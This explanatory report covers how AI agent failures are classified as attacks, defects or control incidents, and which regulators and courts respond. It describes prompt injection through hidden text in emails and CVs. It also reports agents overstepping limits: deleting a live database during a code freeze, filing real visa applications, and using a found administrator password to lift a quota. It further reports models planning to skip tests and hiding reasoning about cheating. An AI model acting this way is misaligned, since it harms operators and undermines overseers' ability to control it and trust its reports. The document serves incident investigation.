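# How incident classification decides which institutions respond to AI agent failures

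## Incidents, labels and the institutions behind them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it take actions, often many in sequence, towards a goal. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer mail, fill in web forms and make payments. When an agent causes harm, several public bodies might respond, from a computer emergency response team to a court, but each deals only with certain kinds of event. Incident classification means deciding what kind of event took place and matching it to the rules those bodies act under.

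In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer uses an office agent to answer routine email. The agent sends a stranger a reply with a spreadsheet attached that lists the names, addresses and orders of 3,000 customers.

An earlier email may have contained hidden text telling any AI system that read it to send back the customer list. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where an attacker places hostile instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them. In that case the retailer has suffered an attack, and the obvious body to contact is a computer emergency response team (CERT). Alternatively, the software that connects the model to the address book may have swapped two contacts with similar names. The retailer then has a faulty product, which is a matter for product regulators and the courts that award compensation for defective products. A third possibility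 is that nobody tampered with anything and every tool worked, but the agent, told to close enquiries quickly, sent the whole file because that was the fastest way to answer a question, even though the retailer had told it never to share customer records. That would be an alignment failure, and the people who know most about those work for AI regulators and government AI safety institutes.

Whichever explanation proves right, a stranger has the customers' details, and a data protection authority will want to know about it.

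### What the terms mean

The retailer is the agent's operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent and sets its task and limits. The EU AI Act uses "operator" more widely. Its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, also include manufacturers, importers and distributors. The Act calls an organisation in the retailer's position a "deployer", and the company that puts the system on the market under its own brand a "provider". Anyone filling in an EU form needs these two terms because providers and deployers have different duties.

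Official definitions of an agent vary little. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), describes an agent as a model plus software that gives it tools, and notes that one system may contain several sub-agents. For classification, the sequence of actions matters most. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an event involving an older AI system may consist of a single input and its output, whereas an agent incident unfolds across reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory. The same incident can include a hostile email at one step and a badly configured tool three steps later.

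Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke limits that someone had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on this distinction. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes "near harm" events, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments adopt, requires harm to have happened. Two cases in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 agent events, show why the distinction is useful. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a live production database, which the registry codes as realised. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot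 leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry codes this case as demonstrated.

The three labels need more care, since people use them loosely.

The term *security breach* usually suggests an intruder. Pustozerova and colleagues describe conventional security reporting as built around a malicious actor who exploits a weakness and a system operator who is the victim. The formal term, *cybersecurity incident*, is broader and covers any event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks security rules. The US statutory definition, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote, includes violations of "acceptable use policies", so the retailer's email could be a cybersecurity incident even without an intruder.

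A *software defect* is a flaw in a product's design, build or configuration that keeps it from doing what its users are entitled to expect. The swapped contacts are a clear example.

An *alignment failure* is an incident in which the agent, without an attacker, pursued something its operator did not intend. It involves uninstructed action, which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. US federal agencies now have a related term, "control incident", for significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits or human oversight. Hoefer (2026) gives an example in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic was testing a model by having it fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model, with no attacker involved, found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete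 visa applications there in May and August 2026.

Even so, an engineer could reasonably blame the test environment, which let the model reach the live site. The boundary between a defect and an alignment failure is often this unclear. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Somebody chose to publicise these incidents, so the proportion may not hold for those that companies keep private. But if the proportion is roughly right, "attack", the label with the best-established emergency response, fits only a minority of harmful incidents.

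### Who might respond

A CERT, which EU law calls a CSIRT, receives reports of attacks and vulnerabilities and coordinates the response. *The Tasks of a CSIRT under NIS 1 and NIS 2* (2023), from the Luxembourg research project EnCaViBS, lists its duties under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. It must monitor threats and incidents nationally, help organisations that ask for it, and issue early warnings. A CERT can press a vendor for a patch and tell everyone else to install it, but it does not fine anyone. Its staff know intrusions, malicious software and network logs, but most have had far less practice working out why a model took one action rather than another.

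Data protection authorities enforce privacy law and receive reports of personal data breaches. The GDPR's *Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers* lets them order a company to hand over information, audit how it handles data, and enter its premises. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which does this job for the EU's own institutions, lists remedies that include ordering an organisation to tell the people affected, banning it from processing data, and fining it (EDPS, 2019). National authorities hold the same kinds of power over companies. They specialise in the lawful handling of personal data, and can ask why an email assistant had access to 3,000 records without first deciding whether its model was misaligned.

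A market surveillance authority is a national body that checks products on the market. Its powers are the most forceful of any body described here. The European Union's market surveillance regulation (2024 text) allows it to inspect without notice, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, order a company to fix a product, and have the product withdrawn or recalled if the company does not. These authorities developed around physical goods, and they are best at testing a product against a standard. Under the AI Act, they also receive reports about high-risk AI systems, the class the Act regulates most heavily.

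For some agents that job passes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, gives the office exclusive charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If the company that trained the model also built the retailer's agent, that company answers to the AI Office, whereas a smaller firm that built the agent on somebody else's model answers to a national authority. The retailer stays under national supervision either way. The AI Office can demand access to a system and explanations of it, order a company to preserve data, carry out inspections, recall systems and impose fines. It may also appoint outside experts, which matters because it has to reason about how a model behaves.

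The United States has no federal counterpart. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) find that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents broke out of their limits, and that existing duties come largely from the states. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most powerful models report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which ordinarily handles disasters.

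AI safety institutes test advanced models for governments. Their staff are the best able to rerun an agent's behaviour and work out what caused it, but the institutes usually can't make companies report anything. Britain's AI Security Institute had its own incident in July 2026, involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The institute published it as a numbered "Security Incident", while *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines the same event as a question of the model's alignment, and both descriptions can be accurate.

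Unlike all of these institutions, a court applying product liability law waits for someone to sue. It can award compensation, which no regulator in this list exists to do. Judges are generalists and depend on expert witnesses for the technical facts.

Specialists have not settled how these bodies should divide the work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) drew more than 400 participants in May. The institute's summary treats attacks on AI systems and harms from malfunction or unintended actions as parts of one subject, and lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities" among the remaining work.

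### Labels and triggers

Calling the retailer's email a breach, a bug or a rogue AI creates no legal duty. Everyday labels can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues came across a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error.

A statutory definition gets its legal force from a trigger, the fact it requires before a duty to report, or an authority's power to act, arises. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish such definitions from schemes for sorting incidents. Several sorting schemes can coexist because each can be used to answer a different question about the same event, but conflicting legal definitions cause friction because "a definition fixes obligations".

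The everyday label still has an indirect effect, because it leads people to one set of rules and they can miss a trigger in another. If a manager hears "bug", the problem goes to the engineers, who may never ask whether personal data left the company. A manager who hears "hack" calls the security team, which probably has a contact at the CERT but may never have dealt with an AI regulator.

Some triggers depend on what caused the incident. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Fischer and Presta explain, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is hard to identify such a person when an agent acted by itself. The federal definition of a control incident, by contrast, excludes events in which an attacker directed the agent.

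Other triggers depend on consequences. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition applies regardless of why the system failed. NIS2 doesn't require an attacker either, because its definition, in the copy published by Springlex (2022), covers any event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. The law therefore gives CERTs a broader role than dealing with hacking, which is commonly thought to be their only job.

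Other triggers depend on who built or ran the system. A duty may apply only to the provider of a high-risk system, or only to a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most powerful models.

Many definitions combine these. SB 53 applies to frontier developers and defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events, which Sidhu and colleagues set out:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury;
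- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has come to harm. New York has adopted the same definition.

| Institution | Trigger | Main power |
|---|---|---|
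| CERT | Consequence and actor: a significant compromise of data or services at an organisation that NIS2 covers | Help contain the damage, warn others |
| Data protection authority | Consequence: a breach of security that exposes, alters or destroys personal data | Demand information, ban processing, fine |
| Market surveillance authority | Consequence and actor: a serious incident with a high-risk AI system; also any unsafe or non-compliant product | Order a fix, withdrawal or recall |
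| AI Office | Consequence and actor: a serious incident involving a provider under its supervision | Demand access and documents, recall, fine |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Actor, with cause or consequence: one of four listed events at a frontier developer | Receive reports |
| AI safety institute | Usually none; companies cooperate by choice | Test the model, publish findings |
| Court (product liability) | Cause and consequence: a defect that caused someone damage | Award compensation |

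In the retailer's case, personal data reached a person with no right to it, so the event meets the data protection authority's trigger under all three explanations. It also fits the NIS2 definition of an incident, but a furniture retailer is probably not among the organisations that must report one. An assistant that answers mail is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. California's definition is even less likely to apply, because nobody died and the retailer trains no models. A customer who lost money through the leak might sue.

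Small changes to the facts can greatly change which institutions respond. If the same agent worked in a hospital, sent out patient records and corrupted the originals, and a patient died because a doctor could not read them, the CERT and the data protection authority would both have grounds to respond. A court probably would too, and an AI regulator might, depending on what the agent was for and who built it. If the agent were still in the shop but the file held wholesale prices instead of customer data, quite possibly no one would have to report the incident to any authority. That holds even if the agent knowingly ignored a direct order, which is the case a safety researcher would most want to study.

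Real cases can be just as hard to classify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company told the AI Office. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether the law required the company to do so.

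## Working out whether the agent was attacked, faulty or acting uninstructed

Some reporting duties depend on what caused an incident, so whoever handles the incident needs at least a provisional explanation early on. The investigator first saves the records, then uses them to reconstruct the agent's sequence of actions, and finally asks who directed the step that caused the harm. A team that starts with the last question may lose the evidence before saving it.

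### Saving the evidence

A model acts on its context: the instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool results it has been given so far. Pustozerova and colleagues, whose paper draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, warn that a manipulated context may exist only briefly and leave no trace. They want operators to store the full context in tamper-proof form. An engineer who restarts an agent to stop the damage may erase the hostile text that caused it, but an agent left running may overwrite its own memory. If the damage can wait a few minutes, the operator should cut off the agent's network access, disable its passwords and copy its state before shutting it down.

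Preparation makes this much easier. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list in advance every account and key their AI systems use, trace where the data flows, and decide what they can isolate without stopping production. CISA gives similar advice on ordinary logs. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the agency wants federal bodies to plan their logging around whether they could use the logs during an attack.

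The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a slow compromise may go unnoticed for longer. For example, an attacker might plant one false note a week in an agent's memory, none of them alarming on its own. By the time the agent acts on the accumulated notes, the operator may have deleted the log of the first. The Act also doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation between agents. Its logging rules apply to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so the six-month minimum is not yet compulsory under the Act.

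The model's developer may hold a second copy of the agent's inputs and outputs, but perhaps not for long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic at the time kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some customers, it normally stored nothing.

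### Rebuilding the sequence of actions

Ezell and colleagues borrow their method from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a crash from the pilot's error back to how the airline was managed. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data, learning method, standing instructions and the code connecting the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. They use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour and make no claim that agents have human-like minds.

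Investigators need different records to test different causes. For example, a user's prompt provides evidence about context, and a log from the connecting code provides evidence about the system. Pustozerova and colleagues add records that matter when somebody may have tampered with the agent, especially memory reads and writes and the chain of delegation (who or what passed the task to whom).

| Record | What it helps to settle |
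|---|---|
| Activity log, with times: prompts, retrieved text, reasoning, outputs | Whether hostile text reached the model before the harmful step |
| Tool calls: what the agent sent and what came back | Whether the tool did what the model asked |
| Memory reads and writes | Whether someone planted an instruction in an earlier session |
| Permissions, account used, chain of delegation | Who started the task, and whether the agent went beyond the access it had |
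| Model, tool and software versions, with change logs | Whether the behaviour began with an update |

Tool calls are the most useful evidence for telling a software fault from the agent's own behaviour. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish a tool that malfunctions, which is the tool's fault, from an agent that picks the wrong tool, sends it the wrong values or uses several tools in a bad order. They also want operators to record what an agent was able to do, what it did, and whether it acted under a user's account or its own.

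Putting these records on one timeline takes care because the parts of an agent system may run in parallel on machines whose clocks disagree. A raw log may also show only a click on one region of a web page, when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve". The agent, or an attacker who controls it, may also have altered the logs, so the most trustworthy copy is one the agent could not reach.

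The reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, is the most tempting record to rely on because it can be very revealing. In one OpenAI evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, a model's trace contained its plan to cheat by skipping the tests it was supposed to pass. But they also cite research in which written reasoning did not match the process that produced the answer, and other work in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. A trace that mentions a limit and includes a plan to get around it is therefore strong evidence, but an innocent-looking trace proves much less.

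No single organisation is likely to have all the evidence needed to work out why an agent acted as it did. The operator usually knows the agent's task and permissions, the developer has the training records and may be the only one with the full reasoning trace, and a user may have account settings that neither of them can see. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that established incident response frameworks do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It warns that an organisation unable to tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more of its systems than it needs to.

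### AI as the object or the subject

Once investigators have reconstructed the sequence of events, they need to classify the incident. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation to NIST's workshop in May. In an "AI under attack" incident, someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information stored on any of them. Their examples include prompt injection, theft of a model and poisoned training data. In an "AI-induced" incident, the use or failure of AI causes harm in some way other than a security compromise. This category includes criminals' use of a model to help build a weapon, as well as malfunctions such as invented facts and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want.

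NIST divided its own planned work in the same way, with one project to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The workshop report, IR 8621, published on 2 November, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a similar division between intentional and unintentional incidents at the workshop. It listed an AI's unauthorised decisions as "unintentional", alongside user error and gradual changes in data.

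The split works well for deciding whether to call a security team. It is less useful afterwards, because "malfunction" is so broad that it would include a mixed-up address book, an invented legal citation and an agent that evades its operator's controls. A hijacked agent also fits both sides of the split, since somebody attacks it and it then harms others. The working definitions put that case under attacks, because the AI-induced category excludes harm that results from a security compromise.

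### The federal definitions of October 2026

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a narrower category, the control incident, in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The guidance uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write "AI".

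The definition sets no threshold for "significant". The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work and ask organisations to create their own scores, so two companies could disagree about whether the same event is significant.

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker ordered it. According to a footnote, instructed actions include those that result from a prompt injection and those of an intentionally backdoored model, which somebody has secretly built to misbehave on cue. The agencies would not treat such actions as the "primary cause" of a control incident. To call an action uninstructed, an investigator therefore has to show that no attacker was involved, which is hard to do from incomplete logs. If part of the context is missing, the investigator can conclude only that no attack was found, not that none occurred.

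The wording also doesn't account for people who are neither operators nor adversaries. Ezell and colleagues describe a car dealership's agent with the standing instruction "you are a car salesman bot", which might still comply when a customer asks it to research something unrelated. Read literally, the definition counts that research as uninstructed, even though the customer asked for it. This example is trivial, but it would be more serious if a customer innocently asked for a file that turned out to contain other people's bank details, and the agent sent it.

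The limits can be "explicit or implicit", so the operator need not have written them down, but they must concern the scope of the task or human oversight. An agent that writes an inaccurate sales report has done its job badly but stayed within its task. The incident can happen in development, evaluation or use, and it need not cause harm or affect anyone outside the organisation. An agent that breaks out of a test environment can cause such an incident even if it damages nothing.

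This also changes what counts as a near miss. The agencies define it as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. If an agent finds an administrator's password and plans to use it but runs out of time, that is a near miss. If the agent logs in and only looks around, the event is probably a full incident, and a manager who counts anything that ended without damage as a near miss will misclassify it.

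In a second footnote, the agencies compare control incidents with cybersecurity incidents, using the definition in federal statute and in NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). They identify a control incident by its *source*, the AI system itself, and a cybersecurity incident by its *target*, the system or information at risk. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone directing it to. An agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or spends money without authority may cause only a control incident. The footnote's examples of control incidents include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", so an operator can't reclassify such an event as a mere configuration problem because an employee introduced the weakness. Elsewhere in the guidance, the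 agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit such weaknesses frequently.

The agencies' guidance also covers notifying the government. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they note that the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

### A decision sequence

Combining these definitions with the records gives four questions about the harmful step, meaning the action that did the damage or crossed the limit.

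1. Did an adversary direct it? Check everything the model read, including its memory and the descriptions of its tools, and look for tampering with the model itself. If the answer is yes, the event is an attack.
2. Did the tools do what the model asked? Compare what the agent sent with what happened. If the two differ, the event is a software defect.
3. Did the operator direct it? If someone with authority ordered that particular action, the agent followed instructions, and attention moves to the person who gave them.
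4. Did it break a limit on the task or on human oversight, written or implied? If it did, and the action was significant, the event is a control incident. If it didn't, the agent did a permitted job badly, which is usually a defect.

The investigator can answer "unknown" to any of these questions. Whatever the answers, the investigator must separately establish which data, systems, people or money the incident affected, because many reporting duties depend only on that.

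A control incident is not always an alignment failure. An agent that misreads a label and wipes the wrong server may well cause a control incident, because the definition doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to do, whereas the definition of an alignment failure does. Most of the incidents without an attacker that Wang and colleagues collected look more like mistakes of this kind than deliberate evasion of limits.

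Four invented cases show how the questions work.

A recruitment firm's agent ranks job applications. It opens a CV that contains white text on a white background, and two steps later it emails the shortlist, with salaries, to an outside address. The activity log shows the hidden text entering the context just before the email, and the address in the tool call matches the one in the text. The first question is enough to classify this as an attack and a cybersecurity incident. Under the agencies' footnote, the email is not a control incident because the instruction was injected.

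A clinic's purchasing agent orders 12 boxes of gloves, and the supplier delivers 12 pallets. The agent's context contains nothing hostile. Its call to the ordering tool contains "12" and "box", but the message that reached the supplier contains the code for pallets. According to the change log, a programmer edited the table of units the day before. The cause is a software defect in the tool, which would have produced the same order for a human clerk.

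A lettings company tells its AI agent to collect quotes from three plumbers. The agent collects them, accepts the cheapest and pays a deposit of £1,800 from a saved card. The payment tool worked, and nobody inside or outside the company had asked for a payment. No written rule forbade one, but a request for quotes implies that the agent should not pay anyone. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of control incidents, so this is one if £1,800 counts as significant. It is probably not a cybersecurity incident unless the payment also broke one of the company's security or acceptable use policies.

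The last agent is told to finish an analysis on a university's shared computers within a fixed quota. An administrator has left a password in a folder that every account can read. The agent reads it, logs in as the administrator, raises its own quota and suspends other researchers' jobs. The decisive evidence is the record of which account made each change, which shows that the agent exceeded its access. The quota was an explicit limit, so this is a control incident with the agent as its source. It is also a cybersecurity incident with the university's computers as the target, because other users lost access to them. The administrator's mistake needs to be fixed, but it doesn't affect either classification.

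### Where the sequence runs into trouble

Real incidents often have more than one cause. Suppose the hidden text in the CV had asked only for the shortlist, and the agent had also sent every applicant's passport scan. An attacker directed the first disclosure but not the second. The best solution is to ask the questions about each harmful step separately and accept two answers. The federal phrase "primary cause" allows for more than one cause, but the guidance's definitions give no rule for ranking them. Ezell and colleagues treat every incident as a chain, and they find likely contributors from all three of their groups in EchoLeak, the flaw that let a crafted email extract data from Microsoft's Copilot. They think categories should help people find fixes, which is good advice for engineers but less helpful to someone filling in a form with one box for the cause.

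Systems with several agents can be even harder to diagnose. Pustozerova and colleagues note that every component may perform as expected while the fault arises only from how they interact. Following the sequence may then reveal no single bad step, and the defect most likely lies in the design of the whole system.

Vague instructions make the third and fourth questions harder to answer. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for "a concise summary", which is open to interpretation, with a request for three sentences. They also cite a 2024 case in which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to a desktop computer and then walked away. The agent modified the computer's system and left it unusable. Most people would agree that asking only for a connection implied a limit on what the agent should do.

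Many cases will be less clear than that. After an incident, an operator has an incentive to claim limits that it never stated, while a developer has an incentive to read the instructions as permitting the action. What the operator wrote beforehand should therefore count for more than what it says later. If it wrote nothing about the disputed limit, a fair test is whether a competent employee given the same instructions would have felt authorised to take the action. Classification can also be difficult when the instructions are clear. An agent may faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user, and Pustozerova and colleagues observe that whether this is a security incident depends on whom the system was meant to guard against.

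A flaw in training can make an incident both a product defect and an alignment failure. For example, a coding agent whose developer rewarded it in training whenever its tests passed might later delete a failing test and deliver broken code. The product is defective because of how the developer trained it, and the agent also pursued something its operator did not want. Ezell and colleagues would similarly classify badly specified rewards as system factors, contextual factors or both, depending on which helps to find a remedy.

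It can be much harder to prove that training was to blame. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with full access to its own records, the company could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination. A deliberately planted flaw would be a backdoor, and under the federal footnote the model's actions would count as instructed. An operator who rents the model can't tell a planted flaw from an accidental one by watching what the agent does, but the developer's training records might show the difference.

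Rerunning the incident can help investigators find the cause, and Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the exact model version and settings for this purpose. Because agents don't behave identically every time, investigators should repeat the test several times both with and without the suspect text. If the behaviour disappears whenever the text is removed, an attack becomes much more likely. If it continues with clean inputs, investigators should look more closely at the model, its standing instructions and the connecting code.

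Reports may be due long before anyone has established whether the agent was attacked, faulty or acting uninstructed. The victim has the least evidence, because it sees only an intruder in its systems and has no access to the agent's instructions or reasoning. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit on classification, at least, since identifying a control incident depends on facts that usually only the operator and the developer can check. The guidance does ask organisations to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents and supply information. A victim can also report a cybersecurity incident immediately, because that definition depends on what happened to its own systems.

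An operator's first report should separate what people observed from what they infer. It can state what the agent did and when, which account it used, what it affected and which limits it crossed, and list the cause as suspected or unknown until the evidence improves. Hoefer argues more broadly that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. Committing to a cause too early can also damage the investigation. A team convinced it has a bug may patch and restart the agent, and lose its context. A team convinced it has an intruder may spend five weeks searching network logs, by which time the developer's copy of the agent's prompts, kept for only 30 days, has expired.

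## What incident taxonomies record, and how reliably

Researchers and volunteers also classify AI incidents, mostly from press articles and security advisories, without the logs that an operator's investigator can read. A company or regulator looking for similar cases will probably start with the catalogues these researchers and volunteers compile. Anyone who has to send an incident to an authority therefore needs to know what the labels record and whether two people would choose the same labels for the same incident.

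### Causes, harms and methods of attack

The AI Incident Database had passed 1,500 entries by July 2026, according to the current version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024). The database hosts several classification schemes, two of which cover why a system failed.

Coders using the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) record what the system was for, what technology it used and which technical fault led to the harm. For a face recognition system, the fault might be training data that represented some groups badly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that coders mark each answer "known" or "potential" and keep the passage that supports it, because public reports often leave the technical cause open. GMF works poorly when nothing malfunctioned, as with a deepfake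 that does what its maker wanted.

MIT's causal taxonomy is much coarser. The coder decides whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the scheme to the AI Incident Database, tags 51% of incidents as intentional. That figure includes people who use AI to do harm without breaking into it, such as a fraudster who makes a deepfake video, so it can't be read as the share of attacks on AI systems. Deepfake video generation is the most common purpose of the systems in the tracker.

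Other schemes describe the harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. Its coders also distinguish harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's second taxonomy sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains, including a subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The OECD's definition of an AI incident lists four kinds of harm: to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, and to property, communities or the environment.

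The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers news reports of incidents and hazards, with more than 16,600 entries by July 2026. The OECD's separate reporting framework has 29 criteria and covers both cause and harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the person filing a report states whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, selects factors such as overreliance or human error, and names the groups affected.

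Security specialists use separate schemes to classify methods of attack. ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and had 31 case studies in July 2026. OWASP, a community of software security practitioners, publishes a list of ten risks for agents. One is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which an attacker's text redirects the agent. Another, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", covers agents using a legitimate tool unsafely but within their permissions.

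Of the OWASP categories, "Rogue Agents" sounds most like an alignment failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* assigns it when an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope, even if an adversary operates the agent. A reader who sees only the category therefore can't tell whether there was an attacker.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The registry is the most detailed public attempt to apply such codes to agents. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, incident databases and court records, and collected 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Every record needed a source they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. They excluded another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

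One curator made or settled the initial labels. Separate labels record who acted, how the event became public, and whether a real party suffered a consequence. Each record counts once, whether it describes a single deleted database or a campaign with thousands of victims, so the totals don't measure how many people were affected.

Of the 487 records, 36 (7%) fall outside the scope of OWASP's list for agents. Most of these are perception and planning failures in systems that don't use generative AI. The other 451 have 964 codes in total, an average of 2.1 each.

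The 7% figure depends heavily on which incidents the curators included. They excluded deepfakes, audits of biased output and disputes over training data, so most of the remaining incidents fit a security list for agents. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, tested OWASP's related list for language-model applications on a broader collection of incidents. More than a third of their 6,639 labelled incidents fell outside that list, including discriminatory hiring tools and wrongful identifications by facial recognition.

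An OWASP code doesn't prove that anyone attacked the system. The registry has 92 "safety failures" in which no adversary supplied the trigger. Only 36 records lack a code, so at least 56 of those failures have one. Someone who took the code as proof of an attack would send those failures to a security team in the mistaken belief that an adversary triggered them.

The registry also leaves open whether attacks make up a minority of harmful agent incidents. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 86% of their harmful agent incidents. But in the part of the registry closest to their subject, generative systems in which the agent itself acted, only 34 of the 81 records involving real harm (42%) were safety failures without an adversary. Neither collection is a random sample. More than half of the registry's records come from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, but these account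 for only three of the 81 harmful cases, so they can't explain the gap. The choice of sources and the rules for counting a campaign as one event probably matter more.

For an investigator, the registry's worst gaps concern limits and permissions. Its sources don't establish how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 cases, and every record lists the agent's level of access to tools as unknown, so investigators can't use the registry to determine whether an agent exceeded what its operator allowed. The curators also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could have affected which events they collected and how they coded them.

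### One deletion under three schemes

The Replit case shows how much the labels leave out. The coding agent reportedly deleted the database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to change anything. The user had delegated a coding task, and the agent ran several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one. Someone classifying the incident from those facts would probably choose the labels below.

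| Scheme | Likely result | What the coder had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Caused by an AI, unintentional, after deployment | That ignoring an instruction doesn't make the deletion intentional |
| CSET harm framework | Tangible harm that occurred, as loss of data | Whether lost data counts as property damage or financial loss |
| OWASP list for agents | Tool Misuse and Exploitation, perhaps also Rogue Agents | Whether the agent had permission to delete, and whether the freeze limited its authorised scope |

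All three results can be true, but none identifies which institution should respond. A data protection authority would need to know whether the database held personal data. A CERT would want to know which service went down and whether the organisation running it falls under NIS2. A court would ask who lost what and whether the product was defective. The results also omit the country where the harm occurred, which determines whose laws apply.

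Some labels hint at which rules apply. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to apply both MIT taxonomies, along with a harm scale based on CSET's work, to the whole AI Incident Database. A high score for "privacy infringement", one of the scale's ten categories, is a good reason to check the rules on personal data. The tool also estimates each system's risk class under the EU AI Act. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, 35% of incidents would involve the high-risk class. Whether an incident must be reported also depends on what happened and who provided the system.

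In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three incident repositories and classified the responses reported in them, creating a category for legal, regulatory and enforcement actions. Each entry relies on one media article. The labels can show that a regulator reportedly acted, but not whether a different authority should have.

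### How often coders agree

Few researchers have measured agreement on AI incident labels, and nobody appears to have tested whether people can consistently distinguish between attacks, defects and alignment failures in AI agents. The available studies cover related questions, often with very small samples.

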